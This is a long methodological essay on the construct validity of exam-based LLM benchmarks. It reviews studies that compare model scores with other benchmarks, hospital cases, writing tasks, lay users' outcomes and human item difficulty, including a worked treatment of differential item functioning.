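*Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* reports a very high correlation for a fairly small test. Researchers at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, took 1,003 multiple-choice questions from exams held between 2009 and 2022 in the university's access course for applicants over 25. The dataset, UNED-ACCESS 2024, covers 11 subjects, with between 24 (advanced mathematics) and 248 (psychology) questions per subject. Professional translators put all the questions into English by hand. The university doesn't usually release the answers, though the researchers occasionally found past exams online with the right answers marked in pen.

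Twelve models answered the questions in both languages, giving only the letter of an option. The researchers calculated a score corrected for guessing in each subject and averaged the 11 subjects with equal weight. The models ranked nearly the same in both languages. Five models, including the best, scored slightly higher in Spanish than in English, while the weakest models scored lower. Leniachat, a small model designed for Spanish, scored 0.11 in Spanish and 0.15 in English.

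To compare the dataset with an established benchmark, the researchers gave the same models 2,822 English questions from ten MMLU subjects of roughly the same level. They call this set MMLU-10. The guess-corrected scores in English were:

| Model | UNED-ACCESS | MMLU-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
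| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Leniachat | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.98. The researchers conclude that their dataset, despite its small size, is diverse and representative enough to measure performance by model and by discipline.

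The result is good evidence that the two tests rank a wide range of models alike, but weaker evidence of how small a test can be. These models range from nearly useless to very good, so even a short test would sort most of them. Based on a rough calculation from the spread of their scores, 40 questions drawn at random from UNED-ACCESS would still correlate with MMLU-10 at about 0.87. Sorting models of similar strength is harder. The top three are within 0.03 of each other on both tests, and Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B swap places from one test to the other.

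The claim about disciplines is harder to accept. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.44 in advanced mathematics on the Spanish version, which corresponds to 15 right answers out of 24. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 0.14 to 0.68 on the guess-corrected scale. Weighting the disciplines equally also makes each advanced mathematics question count about ten times as much as a psychology question, so the overall average is less precise than it could be with 1,003 questions.

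The correlation also doesn't show whether models scored higher on one test than the other. Llama 2 7B scored 0.32 on one test and 0.13 on the other, while the leading models scored about the same on both. The researchers suggest that the UNED questions may be somewhat easier, or that models may have seen variants of them.

More importantly, the study includes no human scores on either test, so the 0.98 correlation can't show whether a score means the same thing for a model as for a person. It shows that UNED-ACCESS, which consists of real exam questions, ranks models much as another model benchmark does. The two tests also differ in the subjects they cover, with Spanish language and literature only in UNED-ACCESS and physics and world history only in MMLU-10. Their near-perfect agreement despite this suggests that something broader than knowledge of particular subjects determines the ranking.

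### Twelve models are a small sample

Suppose the developer of the nursing benchmark gives it and the licensing exam to 12 models and finds a correlation of 0.90. The usual confidence interval for a correlation relies on a conversion that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n models, Fisher's z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). A correlation of 0.90 gives z = 1.47, and 12 models give a standard error of 0.33. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.82 to 2.13, which converts back to correlations from 0.67 to 0.97. With a correlation of 0.97, the benchmark could nearly replace the exam for ranking models, but with 0.67, the exam scores would account for less than half of the variation in benchmark scores.

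Only adding models can narrow the interval by much. Adding questions makes each model's score more precise, which raises a correlation that chance errors had weakened.

The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, which they rarely are. Models from one developer often share training data and design, so a second model from the same family adds less information than a model from elsewhere. The 12 models in the UNED study come from about five families. If 12 related models provide as much information as six independent ones, the interval around 0.90 widens to between 0.33 and 0.99. Six is only an illustration, since nobody knows the right number for a given set of models. The interval around the UNED correlation widens less because the correlation is so high. It is 0.93 to 0.995 with 12 independent models and 0.82 to 0.998 with six.

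### Why unrelated tests correlate

Even a precisely measured correlation of 0.90 may have little to do with nursing, because the general factor in model scores can make two tests correlate strongly when their subjects have nothing in common.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Factor analysis looks for a few unseen dimensions that would explain the correlations among many scores. Here, a single dimension accounted for 75% of the variation, so each benchmark's correlation with it was typically about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75). If the benchmarks share only this factor, the expected correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with it, or about 0.75, even if they test different skills.

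The factor is stronger in models than in people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8k, HumanEval, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions). The first principal component, the weighted total of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 90% of it. In human test batteries, the share is typically 40% to 60%.

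Newer models are better at nearly everything, which explains part of the difference. To allow for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The share fell to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but a general factor remained after allowing for release dates.

The correlation between benchmark scores may be weakening. On four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a change.

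A partial correlation estimates how strongly two tests are related beyond what general ability explains. For tests A and B and a measure of general ability G, it is

(r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

Suppose the benchmark and the nursing exam correlate at 0.95, and each also correlates at 0.95 with general ability. The partial correlation between the benchmark and the exam, controlling for general ability, is (0.95 − 0.9025) / 0.0975 = 0.49. Only this moderate relationship could be specific to nursing. With 12 models, the confidence interval around 0.49 runs from −0.16 to 0.84, so there may be no such relationship.

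The measure of general ability has to come from tests other than the two being compared, because including them lowers their partial correlation. For example, when Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had masked. But the first component is almost exactly the average of the five benchmarks, so each model's five remaining scores add up to nearly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.

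### Predictions and a control exam

A better design gives the 12 models a third test that should be only weakly related to nursing, such as a law exam. If the benchmark measures nursing knowledge, it should correlate more strongly with the nursing exam than with the law exam. Adding a pharmacy exam would make the prediction more demanding, because the benchmark's correlation with it should fall between the other two.

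The control exam should resemble the nursing exam in everything except its subject. It needs the same number of answer options, similar difficulty for models and similar reliability. A law exam with only 20 questions would correlate less with the benchmark because its scores contain more chance error, and the benchmark would appear to pass.

Recording the predictions in advance, as Freiesleben recommends, matters because it is easy to explain a pattern afterwards. In Krakauer's data, the strongest correlation after allowing for release dates was 0.90, between the school arithmetic of GSM8k and the programming problems of HumanEval. Anyone predicting from the subjects would have expected GSM8k to correlate most strongly with MATH. Krakauer groups the two as tasks that require carrying out a procedure step by step. This interpretation is plausible but would need testing on new models or benchmarks.

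Comparing two correlations takes more models than most developers test. Suppose the benchmark correlates at 0.90 with the nursing exam and 0.80 with the law exam, and the two exams correlate at 0.85. With 12 models, Williams's test, which accounts for both correlations coming from the same models, gives a p-value of about 0.24. With the same correlations, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only with about 28 independent models. A developer with 12 can still report the result, but only as a hint that the benchmark measures something specific to nursing.

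If benchmark scores correlate as strongly with the law exam as with the nursing exam, the benchmark may still be useful for ranking models. But the correlations are then no evidence that it measures nursing knowledge in particular, and the ranking will probably be wrong for a model with unusual strengths, such as one trained mainly on medical texts.

### Allowing for the size of the models

Much of the general factor may come from scale. Larger models, those with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), usually do better on most tests. A developer can allow for this by predicting each model's benchmark and exam scores from its size, then correlating the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The correlation shows whether models that do better on the benchmark than others of their size also do better on the exam.

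*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns released in February 2026, applies this idea to the scores of 4,395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The scores cover 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks that range from detecting sarcasm to working out which shape a piece of code draws.

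On average, the rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve looking up details in a list. The lowest, 0.11, was between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its size. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted these predictions from the scores, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

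Kearns's structured capabilities model builds size into the factor analysis itself. In simplified form, it has two steps:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

task score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

The loadings show how much each task depends on each capability. The error term accounts for the quirks of a single task, such as confusing instructions. Before fitting the model, Kearns converted the scores so that accuracy rises with capability along an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory, with a floor for guessing.

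An ordinary factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size, and that a general ability factor reported in earlier work probably was too.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore appears to have split up the dominant factor, and adjusting for size made almost no difference to the split. The general factor also remained. The published figures imply that, after subtracting the predictions from size, a single dimension still accounted for about half of the variation across the 19 tasks, compared with roughly three-fifths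 before.

The evidence that the structured model works better is mixed. Adding size improved two measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity, but made the fit slightly worse. Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and predicting the best models' scores on the missing task. The structured model was more accurate than a rival method based on principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks. Its average error was also lower, 1.16 against 1.47, but this difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

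The developer of the nursing benchmark should adjust for model size where possible and still include a control exam. Companies often don't publish the size of their models, but release date or an average score on unrelated benchmarks can be used instead. This adjustment may also remove some of what the developer wants to measure, because a larger model may actually know more about nursing. The adjusted correlation tests whether the benchmark detects anything beyond scale, but the unadjusted correlation is still the better guide to how well the benchmark ranks models.

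### From exam questions to hospital records

Professions set exams to get some assurance that candidates can do the work. In psychometrics, a criterion is an outside result that a test should predict. Psychometricians have studied, for instance, whether doctors' scores on the American licensing exam predict their later professional success. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should hold medical benchmarks for models to the same standard.

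They tried this with MedQA, a popular benchmark of questions from the American licensing exam. For each question, they took the correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten notes in which a doctor had entered that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". They then compared the accuracy of seven models on the exam questions and on the matched cases. The last column below does not appear in the paper but follows from the other three:

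| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, after a right exam answer | Real cases, after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

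Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the exam and the real cases as modest, but the correlation calculated from their table is −0.06, which is close to zero. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.78 to 0.72, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. GPT-4 also has a large influence on the result. It often gave no answer to the real notes, which lowered its score but may have little to do with its medical knowledge.

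The researchers also conclude that a right answer on an exam question is a weak predictor of success on the matching cases, because the fourth column is not much higher than the third. This comparison understates the relationship, since the overall accuracy already includes cases where the model answered the matching question correctly. The last column, which excludes those cases, is a better baseline. PMY MedLlama got 45% of cases right when it had answered the matching question correctly and about 9% when it had not. The difference is large for four of the seven models and close to zero only for GPT-4. Some of it probably reflects diagnoses that are easy in both settings. Even so, the questions seem to test knowledge that matters for real cases, although the total score doesn't show which of the models handles such cases best.

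The general fall in accuracy is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. The real cases had no answer options, and the notes contained many details irrelevant to the decision. Matching by the correct answer can also pair a question with a patient who has little in common with the one it describes. Only the doctor's recorded choice counts as correct, even though another drug might have been reasonable. Doctors who had passed the exam might also lose many points under this scoring. Without their results, a score of 36% on the real cases doesn't show that the exam overstates what a model knows.

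### Language exams and writing

Language exams offer a more direct test, because the skill they certify is easy to observe. In *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, Lothritz and Cabot (2025) tested 45 models on 630 questions from official Luxembourgish exams, from beginner to near-native level. The questions covered vocabulary, grammar, reading and conversation. One of the researchers, a native speaker, had turned the open questions into multiple choice.

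The models then did two writing tasks in Luxembourgish. They wrote headlines for 300 news articles and short descriptions for 300 Wikipedia articles. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the results for grammar and for similarity to a human-written reference. These are the correlations between exam scores and ratings, with the models grouped by number of parameters:

| Writing task and rating | Up to 15 billion (22 models) | 15 to 200 billion (15 models) | Over 200 billion (8 models) | All 45 |
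|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, grammar | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Descriptions, similarity | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Headlines, grammar | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Headlines, similarity | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

A mixed group of models usually produces a higher correlation than a group of similar ones. Here it produced a lower one, because the medium-sized models did extremely badly on the exams but often wrote well. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered 2.6% of the reading questions correctly, while the 8-billion-parameter version answered 50% correctly. About half of the reading and conversation questions were true-or-false, so random guessing would have scored far above 2.6%.

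Poor Luxembourgish alone can't explain a score that far below chance. Lothritz and Cabot counted an answer as invalid if it was ambiguous or differed too much from the options given, and the most likely explanation is that the medium-sized models often failed to answer in the required form. The researchers conclude that the exams are not a suitable test for models of this size. It would be safer to check how many of the models' answers were invalid, correct the procedure and run the exams again. The low correlation for all 45 models is therefore weak evidence against the exams.

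The correlations within the groups are more encouraging, at least for the small and medium-sized models. For the eight largest, they range from 0.09 to 0.78, and with so few models even the 0.78 has an interval from 0.17 to 0.96. The study can't show whether the exams predict writing because they test Luxembourgish or because they reflect general ability, which still differs widely within each group. The researchers used no control, such as an exam in mathematics or German, which might have predicted the ratings equally well.

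### When members of the public use the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies on practical outcomes, examined what happens when people rely on a model's knowledge. It recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, as though it were their own. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

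Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever sources they would normally use at home. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

When the models worked alone from the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 95% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing a course of action than participants who used their own sources instead of a model, and they were worse at naming conditions. The latter group's odds of naming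 a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

To compare these results with exam scores, Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. This gave 30 comparisons, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In all 30, the model's accuracy on the exam questions was higher than its users' success rate at naming conditions, and in 26 it was also higher than their success rate at choosing a course of action. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They report that exam accuracy and users' success were largely uncorrelated.

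This result mainly concerns whether users did better on the medical topics where the model had done better on exam questions. It can't show whether exam scores rank models correctly, because there were only three models. Some topics also had so few questions that their scores would correlate weakly with any measure. Tinnitus had six, and a model that gets five of six right has a Wilson interval from 44% to 97%.

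The gap between the models' own results and their users' results is much better established, and transcripts of the conversations help explain it. Of 30 sampled participants, 16 left important information out of their first message, and only seven of those supplied more symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their 95% when tested alone. Participants often left the right suggestion out of their final answer. The models also made mistakes. For example, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

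The models' results on the full scenarios confirm that they had the medical knowledge, so these findings don't show that the exam questions failed to measure it. The models lacked the ability to draw out missing facts and make their advice clear, which a written exam tests very little, even in people. Doctors learn to question patients in supervised practice, and licensing systems usually assess this skill separately. A high exam score therefore supports a claim about a model's knowledge, but a developer who claims that the model can advise patients also needs evidence of the other skills a doctor must show.

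The data are from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Testing this with simulated patients instead of human participants would be unreliable. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients, it named relevant conditions in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its results for each scenario did not predict the human participants' results.

The study also doesn't show how well licensed doctors would have done if the same participants had consulted them through the same chat window. The doctors too would have received incomplete descriptions, and participants would have ignored some of their advice. If most participants had still reached the right answer, the exam score would clearly be weaker evidence of practical skill in a model than in a doctor. If they had done little better than they did with the models, the difficulty would lie mainly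 in giving medical advice by text.

The developer of the nursing benchmark could make both missing comparisons in one study. The 12 models and a group of licensed nurses would write care plans for the same 30 patients, and experienced nurses would rate the plans without knowing who wrote them. Suppose the models' ratings correlate at 0.70 with their nursing benchmark scores and at 0.68 with their law exam scores. The benchmark would predict the quality of a care plan, but barely better than a test of law does. If nurses who scored 75% on the licensing exam average 7 out of 10 for their plans, and models with the same exam score average 5, that score indicates better practical work from a nurse than from a model.

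## Comparing models and people question by question

Comparing results question by question can show whether the same questions are hard for people and models, which total scores and the correlations between them can't. The developer of the nursing benchmark already has the data for this, because 200 students and 12 models have answered the same 40 items. The simplest analysis correlates the items' difficulty for students with their difficulty for models. Differential item functioning (DIF) is stricter, because it compares people and models of equal overall ability on each item. The strictest analysis compares the test's factor structure in the two groups, meaning which items test-takers tend to do well or badly on together.

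Comparing item difficulty requires only the share of each group that answered each item correctly, which some exam bodies publish. The stricter analyses, differential item functioning (DIF) and factor structure, require each person's answers. Factor analysis also requires far more models than developers usually test.

### Whether the same questions are hard for both

The dosage question, for instance, might have a difficulty of 0.30 for the students and 0.25 for the models. The 40 items give 40 such pairs, and if the two difficulties correlate strongly, the questions that are hard for students are mostly hard for models too. The correlation doesn't measure whether the questions are equally hard for both groups. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a Brazilian national test of 1,031 items on which ten LLMs systematically underestimated the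 difficulty for people. LLMs can still get much of the order of difficulty right, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

The study closest to the example, *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026), used the January 2026 exams that Spanish graduates take to enter specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. It tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with a neutral and an expert prompt, for a total of 12 configurations. On 828 items, the rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45).

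Ceiling effects partly explain why the correlation is below 1. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 items correctly, so four-fifths of the items were equally easy for the models, even where their difficulty differed for people. To allow for this, the researchers simulated models that had the same question difficulties as people but were better by a constant amount. The simulated correlation was 0.63 (range 0.59 to 0.66). The real correlation is clearly lower, so the models' higher ability doesn't explain the whole mismatch. Some questions must be hard for the models for other reasons, probably including images. The models' odds of a right answer were about a third as high on questions with images, even when they received the images.

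The 12 configurations come from only four models made by two companies, so the exact figure may not hold for other models. The simulation is still worth copying, because it replaces an unrealistic target of 1 with a value that a good benchmark could reach.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, measured difficulty separately for each model. Before an LLM picks an answer, it assigns a probability to each option letter. If it assigns the right answer a probability of 90% on one item and 50% on another, the second item is harder for it. The researchers tested 18 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 549 multiple-choice items in reading, history and economics from NAEP, an American school assessment, and 504 multiple-choice reading items from Cambridge exams for learners of English. They presented each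 item four times with its options in different positions and averaged the results.

Large models put nearly all their probability on one option, while people's answers are more spread out. The researchers therefore divided each model's raw scores for the options by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. If the raw scores are 6, 2, 1 and 0, the first option gets 97% at a temperature of 1 and 63% at a temperature of 3. They chose the temperature that brought each model closest to the human answers and tested the models on the same items, so their results show the best case.

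Even so, the correlations with human difficulty were modest. They were highest on the lower-intermediate Cambridge items, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across the 18 models. On the American items, they varied considerably by subject and grade. For some models, the correlations were significantly negative on some fourth-grade history items, meaning that these models tended to be more confident on questions that children found harder. Larger models were not clearly better than small ones at matching the human order of difficulty.

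Säuberli and colleagues asked whether LLMs could stand in for people when an exam body tries out new questions, and concluded that they shouldn't without further training or adjustment. Their results are also evidence against assuming that the questions in an exam-style benchmark have the same order of difficulty for models as for people. The results don't show that the models lack reading skill or historical knowledge, because a strong reader may get different questions wrong from a weak one.

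A developer with 40 items and 12 models will struggle to measure the correlation. If six of the 12 models miss an item, the Wilson interval for its difficulty among similar models runs from 25% to 75%. This noise weakens the observed correlation, just as low reliability weakens a correlation between total scores. With only 40 items, an observed correlation of 0.40 also has a wide interval, from 0.10 to 0.63, which is consistent with both almost no agreement and the value in the Spanish simulation.

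Testing more people does not solve this problem, as Japan's national assessment shows. Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, built a benchmark from the 2022 papers for ninth-grade pupils. With 928,509 pupils, each item's difficulty for people is known to about a tenth of a percentage point. But the benchmark has only 21 items in science, 14 in mathematics and nine in Japanese. A correlation of 0.50 between item difficulty for models and for people would have a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.77 in science and from −0.25 to 0.87 in Japanese.

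Only 20 of those 44 items are multiple choice. Four of these are in mathematics, and three of the 11 models got all four right, so the multiple-choice results can't distinguish between those three models or show which questions are harder for them. The human data is more useful for studying mistakes, since the official reports give the share of pupils who made each type of error. But the reports give only national totals, and without individual pupils' answers nobody can compare pupils and models of equal ability.

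### Knowing what people find hard

Some published correlations measure something other than shared difficulty, even though they look like evidence about it. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tried to predict how hard questions would be for candidates without testing the questions on people. They used 667 retired questions from the American medical licensing exam and 528 from the exam for physician assistants.

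Thirteen models answered the questions, and the researchers recorded whether each answer was right and how confident the model was. Six models also judged difficulty directly, by rating single questions and by deciding which of two was harder. A statistical model combined these signals with basic features of the questions. On questions held back for testing, the correlation between its predictions and difficulty for human candidates was 0.447 for the medical exam and 0.494 for the physician assistants' exam.

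Comparisons between pairs of questions were the most consistent of the LLM signals. Adding the models' own answers improved the predictions only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance. A model can predict that a question will be hard for candidates even when the question is easy for the model, just as a primary school teacher can know which sums children get wrong without making the same mistakes. These correlations therefore provide little evidence of whether the same questions are hard for both models and candidates.

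A developer who can't yet recruit students could still use such predictions, for instance to spot a set of new items that looks much too easy. They can't replace the trial, because a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in difficulty between questions.

### Comparing test-takers of equal ability

Difficulty correlations mix two things, how strong each group is and how particular items behave. DIF analysis separates them. Exam bodies developed it to find questions that are unfair to some group of candidates, such as a mathematics question whose long text holds back people who know the mathematics but are still learning the language. A common version uses logistic regression:

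log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

Log-odds are another way to write a probability, with 0 for an even chance and positive values for anything better. R is the rest score, the number of other items the test-taker got right, which serves as the measure of ability. G is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the log-odds depend only on ability and the item has no DIF.

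Suppose β₀ is −4 and β₁ is 0.2 for one of the nursing items. A student who got 20 of the other 39 items right has a 50% chance of answering this one correctly. If β₂ is 1 and β₃ is 0, a model with the same rest score has a 73% chance. The model has the same advantage in log-odds at every level of ability, which psychometricians call uniform DIF.

The interaction term β₃ lets the model's advantage change with ability, which is called non-uniform DIF. When β₂ is 3 and β₃ is −0.1, if a model with a rest score of 10 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a student with the same score has a 12% chance. At a rest score of 30 their chances are equal, and above 30 the student is more likely to be right.

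### Six chatbots and a chemistry test

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied this method to two tests. One was a diagnostic chemistry test of 22 multiple-choice items, taken by 931 high school students. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with answers from more than 4,800 people.

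They compared these people with an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each chatbot received the whole test as a PDF and returned a list of final answers. The researchers did this 20 times per chatbot, giving 120 answer sheets for each test. They then reduced the data to one chatbot sheet for every ten people and left out people whose ability was outside the chatbots' range.

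They flagged an item if either the group term or the interaction was significant at the 5% level and the two terms together improved the model's fit by at least a set amount. Ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance-exam items met both conditions.

The chemistry results are a striking case of similar totals hiding different patterns. Averaged over the items, the chatbots got 76% right and the students 71%. Yet the correlation between the two groups' results on the 22 items, calculated from the published shares, is −0.07, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.36. A question's difficulty for students gave no useful indication of its difficulty for chatbots. These are nine of the ten flagged items:

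| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | What the item involves, according to two chemistry experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Recognising that table salt consists of ions |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Following a concentration through several changes to a solution |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Applying conservation of mass to a whole system |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Assigning oxidation states |
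| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Reading diagrams of particles in solution |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Reading diagrams of particles in solution |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Calculating a mass from a gas volume in several steps |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Seeing that gas volumes are proportional to amounts |
| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | Not described |

Item 5 is missing from the table because it was a poor question. Students' results on it correlated at only 0.11 with their scores on the rest of the test, and the researchers recommend analysing only items that reach 0.20.

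They arrived at that rule through a placebo test. For each of the two tests, they made 50 datasets in which a random group of 60 students took the chatbots' place, and repeated the analysis. Any item flagged in these datasets had to be a false alarm. Logistic regression flagged no items on the entrance exam. In chemistry it flagged items 5, 9 and 10 eight to 11 times each, and all three had correlations of 0.11 or less with the rest of the test.

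The researchers also tried an older method, Mantel–Haenszel, which divides test-takers into bands of similar ability and compares the groups' odds of success within each band. It raised more false alarms. More seriously, its results reverse which group is favoured on all 20 items that logistic regression flagged. In chemistry, the items it lists as favouring chatbots are exactly the eight on which chatbots scored lower than students.

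Somebody probably reversed a sign when calculating or labelling the Mantel–Haenszel results. Zeinfeld and colleagues suggest that allowing for ability can reverse the direction of a result. That can happen if one group is much stronger overall, but here the averages differ by only five points. The raw scores agree with the logistic regression, so the regression's directions are the ones to use.

### Six models are not 120 test-takers

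The 120 answer sheets come from six chatbots, 20 from each, and sheets from the same chatbot resemble each other far more than sheets from different students do. If a chatbot's answers to the same item correlate at 0.8, the 120 sheets contain about as much information about chatbots in general as seven independent sheets would (120 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 7.4). Logistic regression treats all 120 sheets as independent, so its p-values are much too small for conclusions about chatbots in general.

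The placebo test could not reveal this, because each placebo group consisted of 60 different students. A fairer placebo would draw six students at random and copy each one's paper 20 times with a few small changes. All six students would have about a 12% chance of getting an item with a difficulty of 0.30 right together, and copying their papers would turn those six right answers into 120 out of 120.

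A rough check is to count chatbots instead of sheets. The 47.9% for item 6 is close to three failures among six chatbots. If chatbots were as likely as students to answer it correctly, three or more of six would fail only about 1% of the time, so that difference is probably real. The 86.5% for item 12 is close to five successes out of six. Six random students would do at least that well about 18% of the time, so the result for item 12 is only weak evidence of a real difference.

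The same arithmetic limits what the developer of the nursing benchmark can find with 12 models. Suppose students who match the models in ability have a 70% chance of answering an item correctly. The models would differ significantly from the students only if at most four of them, or all 12, got it right. With 40 items, a few flags would also appear by chance. The analysis can catch extreme differences, but an unflagged item may still favour one group considerably.

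### What the experts made of the flagged items

Two chemistry experts, one of whom leads the annual analysis of the national school-leaving exam, examined the flagged items separately and then agreed on an explanation. They concluded that chatbots do well where fixed rules lead to the answer. On item 12, for example, many students wrongly believe that salt consists of atoms, but the chatbots did not make this mistake. The chatbots did worse where a question relied on drawings, subtle wording or long calculations. In item 15, students must infer from the words "measured under the same conditions" that gas volumes are proportional to amounts, because the question does not state the law.

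The explanation for the diagrams is the most convincing, because it fits the Spanish results for questions with images. The one about long calculations is less convincing, because item 16 also takes several steps and the chatbots scored 49 points higher than the students on it. Asking for a list of final answers may also have discouraged the chatbots from writing out their working on items 14 and 15.

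The experts knew which group each item favoured before they explained why, and they didn't examine the unflagged items for comparison. Diagrams might be just as common among questions that chatbots answered well. A stronger design would have experts predict, from the questions alone, which items will be unusually hard for models, then check the predictions on models nobody has tested yet.

DIF is also relative to the rest of the test. If a model had memorised 30 of the 40 nursing items, its rest score would be high, and the other ten items would look unusually hard for it. The analysis might then flag those ten, even though they were the only items that tested the model's knowledge. Zeinfeld and colleagues mention a related risk, that leaked questions could appear as a chatbot advantage.

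A flag also doesn't mean that the developer should delete the item. Without the nine items in the table, the chatbots' lead over the students would grow from five points to ten. Whether removing them would make the comparison fairer depends on why the chatbots and students performed differently on them. Reading diagrams is part of chemistry, so a test without diagrams would overstate the chatbots' ability by leaving out something they do badly. If the chatbots had failed because the PDF displayed the diagrams wrongly, the developer would need to correct the display and run the test again.

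### Wrong answers and uneven results

When two test-takers both get a question wrong, their choice of distractor is further evidence of whether they think alike. If models make the mistakes that people make, they should tend to choose the same distractors as people.

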